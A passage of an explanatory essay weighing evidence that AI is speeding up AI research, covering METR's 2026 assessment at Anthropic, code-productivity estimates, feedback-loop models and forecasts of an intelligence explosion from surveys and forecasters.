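Test scores were therefore rising quickly while the loss barely changed. Suppose pretraining contributed one of every ten points gained, and then began to improve seven times as fast while everything else stayed the same. The total gain would go from ten points to 16, so overall progress would be only 1.6 times as fast.

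Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, looked for an acceleration in the earlier rise in test scores, using four measures of capability. It found one on three of them, at about the time when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scores on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, rose at a steady rate. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on conditions like these. If so, the acceleration was partly specific to the kinds of task that companies train their models on.

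Growth in METR's time horizons has also sped up. METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early 2026 update, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because the sudden expansion of reinforcement learning can't last. A company that spends 1 per cent of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips. Once reinforcement learning uses half of the compute, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

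It is hard to tell from time horizons alone whether that slowdown has begun. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to test it properly. That range is consistent with anything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold increase.

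Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive, but it can't explain the recent growth, since the best models had passed the 30-minute mark by the end of 2025.

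For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

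These results fit those of CRUX, whose agents did the engineering for a research project well but produced poor papers. Improvement on checkable tasks is real progress, and much of AI research consists of such tasks. But AI may not be able to take over choosing what to work on as soon as this improvement suggests.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR sent staff to work inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was causing faster progress. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks there, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

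Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. It also canceled a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

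METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

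This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models, could explain the public models' scores, with no lasting change of pace. It doesn't explain the internal models' scores, which kept rising quickly afterwards.

The jump could still explain part of the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos together with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. If so, attributing the whole rise to a faster trend would overestimate the current pace, though the change in pace would still be large.

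When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because tests understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which made the later rise look too steep, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

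Reinforcement learning is the most plausible of those other factors. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in the second half of that year, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI writing code, because AI wasn't yet good enough at it. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same one-time acceleration a year later.

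This explanation also fits the lower estimate for all developers. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it includes much of OpenAI's faster period. Anthropic's baseline doesn't include a comparable period, which would make its later acceleration look larger.

The timing is strong evidence that reinforcement learning contributed, but it doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI. By late 2025 Anthropic's engineers were using AI far more than OpenAI's had been in 2024, and METR saw private evidence that outsiders haven't seen. The two causes are difficult to separate because AI programmers may have helped Anthropic expand reinforcement learning sooner than it otherwise could have.

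Anthropic's estimates moved in the same direction as METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly estimated that AI made its research less than twice as fast, while a confidential version of the same document gave a central estimate only slightly below two. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

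Whether the factor is just under or just over two matters mainly because of Anthropic's safety policy, and two has no special significance for an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

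### From code to research

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. This share alone is weak evidence that AI speeds up programming, because engineers could spend as long checking the code as they once spent writing it.

The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also asked successive models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic reported all these figures without an audit, soon after filing to sell shares to the public.

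Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI doesn't help with anything else, the simplest economic model gives

Increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The exponent is the share of time that went to code. The result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. The increase is 2.75 if code is a fairly poor substitute and 3.07 if it is a very good one.

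The raw amount of code also rules out the most extreme bottleneck, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers would spend the time they saved on the other work. Even if code took no time at all, they could do only twice as much of everything, so they would have no reason to produce eight times as much code.

But AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's result falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 after correcting for a factor in the middle of that range and allowing for AI being more helpful with less important code. Researchers may also write barely useful code because writing it has become so easy. Kwa settles on about 2.5 but notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

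AI progress depends on compute as well as labor, so making researchers more productive speeds it up by a smaller factor. Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With 2.5 times as much effective labor and the same compute, research goes about 1.7 times as fast, which matches METR's later estimate of AI's contribution. Both calculations include guesses, so the exact match is partly luck, but it makes an effect of roughly that size more credible.

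People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are less reliable. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers down by about 20 per cent, although they believed it had sped them up by about 20 per cent. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the developers' misjudgement is a good reason to discount the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026.

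### How much gets lost on the way

Even if AI greatly increases the amount of code written, it may improve the next model much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Writing code is one step in making a product, and the other steps didn't speed up nearly as much. Similarly, in the historical production-progress paradox, the number of scientific papers grew far faster than scientific progress.

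The finding is a strong objection to treating lines of code as progress, but it still allows for considerable acceleration. Code rose 2.8-fold and releases rose 1.3-fold, so releases grew roughly as the fourth root of code. If AI research followed the same pattern, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would still make the company about 1.7 times as productive. The pattern may not carry over, because a software release is very different from a better training method.

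The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to the development of their successors, but he expects "lossy self-improvement" instead of an explosion. He argues that friction removes much of the gain, and a larger share of it as companies add agents and compute. In Burtsev's model, this would mean a low χ, the fraction of each gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next system.

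A process can lose most of each gain and still speed up if the remainder keeps the reproduction number above 1. Lambert's argument is most persuasive about the future, when a company may have millions of agents repeating one another's work. The current acceleration suggests that the losses haven't yet become severe.

Arvind Narayanan objects that a long chain separates an AI that completes the tasks people delegate to it from an intelligence explosion. Evidence for the first links doesn't establish the others. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction, although he is much more worried about an explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's assessment shows about each:

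1. More capable AI provides more research labor. Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in test scores brought a large increase in labor.
2. More labor increases total research effort. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of compute, so the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck must be wrong. But the shortage could still appear later.
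3. More research effort produces more capable AI. Some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find, which is modest evidence that research pays off better than he had thought.

Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he expected, but he only moderately raises his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. This seems right, because a company could reach full automation quickly and then find that further progress on the same chips slows.

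The assessment also gives a rough estimate of the loop's current strength. According to dprkay, scores on METR's graph have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast over a year of such gains, each point added a little under 2 per cent to the pace of research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop would sustain itself only if each point added roughly 15 per cent to research effort. At 15 per cent per point, a 29-point gain would have increased research effort more than fiftyfold.

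This is close to Naam's low estimate of the loop's strength, even though it starts from evidence that progress is accelerating. The calculation is crude. Research effort may have risen more than the pace of progress, since extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and AI's contribution may have come mostly in the last few months. But even if the whole effect came from half of those points, each would have added less than 4 per cent. The loop therefore seems well below the threshold for now, though it should strengthen as AI takes over more of the research.

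### Distinguishing a spurt from an explosion

Lorica (2026) emphasizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against an imminent slowdown but weaker evidence for an explosion, partly because Anthropic removed the details and partly because a feedback loop can fade without any single bottleneck if each improvement helps a little less than the one before.

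A doubled pace could be the start of several processes. The table compares three of them, assuming that scores used to rise by 15 points a year and that the pace changes only at the start of each year.

| Total gain after | Temporary doubling | Lasting doubling | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| 2 years | 45 points | 60 points | 90 points |
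| 3 years | 60 points | 90 points | 210 points |

A backlog of pretraining improvements, or the late arrival of reinforcement learning, would produce a temporary doubling. A lasting doubling could come from AI tools that make every researcher more productive but don't keep getting better at it or, as long as compute continued to grow, from a feedback loop below the threshold. Only the last column represents a self-sustaining acceleration, and only if the acceleration continued without more chips.

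All three columns are identical for the first year, and Anthropic's faster pace has lasted only about that long, so the data can't yet show whether the acceleration will compound. Three months into the second year, the totals would be about 34, 38 and 45 points. Those differences would be hard to detect from a handful of new models, when analyses of the existing data already differ on whether the pace has risen 1.1-fold or 2.9-fold. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

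Other data could separate the three processes sooner than test scores could. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of the date. If newer models have a lower loss at the same compute, the improvement comes from better methods or data. If they improve only because they use more compute, the gains would largely stop without more chips. Companies could also measure the progress of their methods directly by retraining small models with the methods they had at different dates.

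Knowing when researchers discovered each method would test the backlog explanation. If most of the improvements behind the 2026 drop were already two years old, OpenAI was catching up. If most were only a few months old, its research had sped up, and records of who or what proposed them would help show how much AI contributed.

Measuring AI's effect on researchers is becoming harder. The clearest test would randomly assign some projects to teams without AI, but Kwa reports that METR couldn't run a new trial like this because developers were too reluctant to work without it. A company could instead give similar teams different generations of AI and the same supply of chips. If each generation added more to the teams' progress than the one before, that would be much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than a single doubling.

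Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher without a lower pretraining loss. Pretraining could then plateau again while AI research continued to accelerate. A complete test would therefore have to track the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, along with the compute used for each. METR saw such data at Anthropic, but the public report omits much of it.

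## What surveyed researchers and forecasters expect

The public data fit both a temporary spurt and the start of an intelligence explosion, so any probability estimate relies partly on judgment. AI researchers and professional forecasters have given many such estimates, but they disagree widely, and many of the newest forecasts depend on the same few pieces of evidence.

### The AI Impacts surveys

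The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The survey took place in October 2023, and 15 per cent of the researchers with a working email address responded. In earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022, researchers from two of those venues answered mostly the same questions.

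One group of participants judged a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and within five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". They were asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The table gives the share of respondents who chose each answer in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

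| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81 to 100 per cent | 12% | 9% |
| 61 to 80 per cent | 17% | 20% |
| 41 to 60 per cent | 21% | 24% |
| 21 to 40 per cent | 24% | 24% |
| 0 to 20 per cent | 26% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even" in all three rounds, but answers were spread quite evenly across the range. In 2023, 47 per cent thought the argument was probably wrong and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. The small differences between the columns could easily be due to chance, since only 232 people answered in 2016 and 299 in 2023.

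AI Impacts gave other participants one of two related questions. Both start from the time when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One group estimated the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. Their median estimate was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within 30, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The other group estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. Their median estimate was 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within 30.

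That last question is the closest of the three to an intelligence explosion, because technology could advance ten times faster simply through the work of millions of AIs, none of them far above the human level. The typical respondent therefore thought a sudden jump to superintelligence was unlikely but, like Chalmers, expected that a few decades would probably be enough to reach it.

AI Impacts did not ask doubters which obstacle they had in mind, but the answers to a separate question offer a hint. That question was how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the price of computing would have hurt the most, and that less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have hurt the least. If they were right, a software intelligence explosion would have to rely on researcher effort and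 algorithms, the less important inputs. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0 or 100 per cent.

Wording can change the answers greatly. Respondents as a whole gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. People asked to name the year by which the first milestone had a 50 per cent chance put it 17 years away. Among those asked for probabilities by fixed years, the figure was 34 years. Answers to the questions about an intelligence explosion are probably just as sensitive to wording. For example, someone could accept that a feedback loop "could" speed up progress tenfold and still expect diminishing returns to prevent that speed-up.

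The answers are also old. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. As of January 2026, AI Impacts listed no newer round of the survey on its blog. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* (2025) presented the survey as new, but the 2047 date in its headline comes from the 2023 survey.

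### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of an explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the forecast as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

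Some of the same people now make up the AI Futures Project, which replaced the scenario's calculations with a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers.

Whether the last stage accelerates depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Under the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, it doesn't, and if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. But the doublings get faster in 38 per cent of his simulations. Diminishing returns are therefore the most important obstacle in this model. Limits on intelligence usually have little effect on how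 long superintelligence takes, and in some runs progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and 60 per cent within three years. The model's three-year estimate was 43 per cent, which he raised mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds better hardware.

The new model also corrected the team's earlier timelines model, which had implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. This correction, together with a lower estimate of how much early AI systems help researchers, made the predicted date for superhuman coding about two years later. So accounting for diminishing returns, which Thorstad emphasizes as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, considerably changed the dates even for people who expect one.

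The dates have since moved earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was late 2029 in that December. It then moved to mid-2028, largely because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). His colleague Lifland, who uses the same model, had a median of January 2030 in August and left a 10 per cent chance that coding would not be fully automated until after October 2070.

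In August the team also started to include the time needed to train a new model before its improvements can be used, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead also allowed for unknown delays, giving a 25 per cent chance that they would make it take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.

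METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

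Even the most aggressive version of their model, from August, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies. To get a new date, they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and the median of those was February 2027. These simulations were a small and extreme minority, so that date relies on an untested part of the model. The simpler extrapolations in the same post, which mostly ignore further acceleration, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They support the general conclusion better, though they assume that a very recent trend will last.

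### Clark, Tadepalli and other forecasters

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast automation rather than acceleration. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave about a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human help, and 30 per cent for 2027. His reason is that AI is mastering one part of AI engineering after another. In 15 months, for example, the best score on a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers rose from about 21.5 to 95.5 per cent. AI was weaker at turning small base models into useful assistants, scoring 25 to 28 per cent compared with 51 per cent for versions made by people.

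Clark thinks AI may lack the creativity needed to fully automate AI research. In his view, most of that research is methodical engineering, but it also needs some unconventional ideas, which AI had not yet clearly produced when he wrote in May. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix. Takeoff would then have failed, at least for this kind of AI. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make such a failure less likely, but in the most famous case a person chose the problem and the starting idea. Even if Clark is right about the date, each new AI system might still be a smaller improvement than the last.

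METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date and uses eight parameters instead of 33. In most of its simulations, AI still becomes at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035.

Tadepalli, the economist who separated efficiency from capability, at first largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic but later became more doubtful. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the findings are evidence about automating AI research, not about what happens afterwards. An AI could surpass every AI researcher and still lack the data to match top experts in other fields. In Chalmers's terms, this is a correlation obstacle rather than one of the three structural ones. Tadepalli finds this obstacle plausible but hasn't settled on it. Tadepalli also objects that more compute for experiments probably explains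 part of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case less of that acceleration would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see an AI close to that level by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

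### How past forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). In late 2025 it asked what score AI would reach on a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

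This miss is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on its survey, reports a 60 per cent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened within a year.

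Other forecasters did better. Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people about AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that the median predictions were close on most benchmarks and too low on one.

Predictions about practical effects have often been too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75 per cent. Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's boost to research was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. By November, Lifland and Kokotajlo's team estimated that this boost was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change must be real progress, but the boost to research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, is also very hard to measure.

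In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, and the forecast in *AI 2027* was more than 110 times too high for both.

Experts who underestimate benchmark scores haven't necessarily underestimated the chance of an explosion. Scores can rise because companies buy more chips or train on similar problems, and neither shows that improvements would keep getting faster without more chips. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, and a 40 per cent chance that an explosion would follow if it did. The chance of both is 12 per cent. If surprising scores raise the first number to 60 per cent, the chance of both doubles to 24 per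 cent, but the chance that automation would lead to an explosion is still 40 per cent. Davidson makes the same distinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The result would be the same if every panelist were certain of moderate progress but expected 23 per cent of the others to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording, according to a later note in *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

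### Who makes the forecasts

People who think an explosion is impossible rarely spend years modeling one, so specialists in the subject are more likely than other researchers to expect one. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes that many people in AI safety and related communities have come to believe that self-improvement and superintelligence are imminent. AI Impacts avoided some of this selection bias by describing its survey only vaguely in the invitations and paying participants, and it found no sign of a large bias in who responded. But its respondents were experts in machine learning, not necessarily in forecasting or the economics of research.

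Employees of AI companies have a financial reason to expect rapid progress, since it makes their shares more valuable. Clark's forecast is easier to trust than most because he based it on public evidence that others can check. Company incentives can also affect forecasts by outsiders who rely on company data. In August the AI Futures Project used surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding. Their estimate had risen from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. Kokotajlo assumed that the staff were exaggerating and used twofold instead. He argued that the rapid rise in the estimates would still be informative unless the exaggeration had also grown, which is quite possible at a company where enthusiasm for AI was rising.

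The forecasts of November 2026 are not independent either. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as its largest single reason for changing its dates, and Davidson also revised his views because of it. The report relies on data that Anthropic provided and mostly kept private. If the report overstates AI's contribution, these forecasts are all too early for the same reason. Their agreement therefore adds much less support than it would if they were based on separate evidence.
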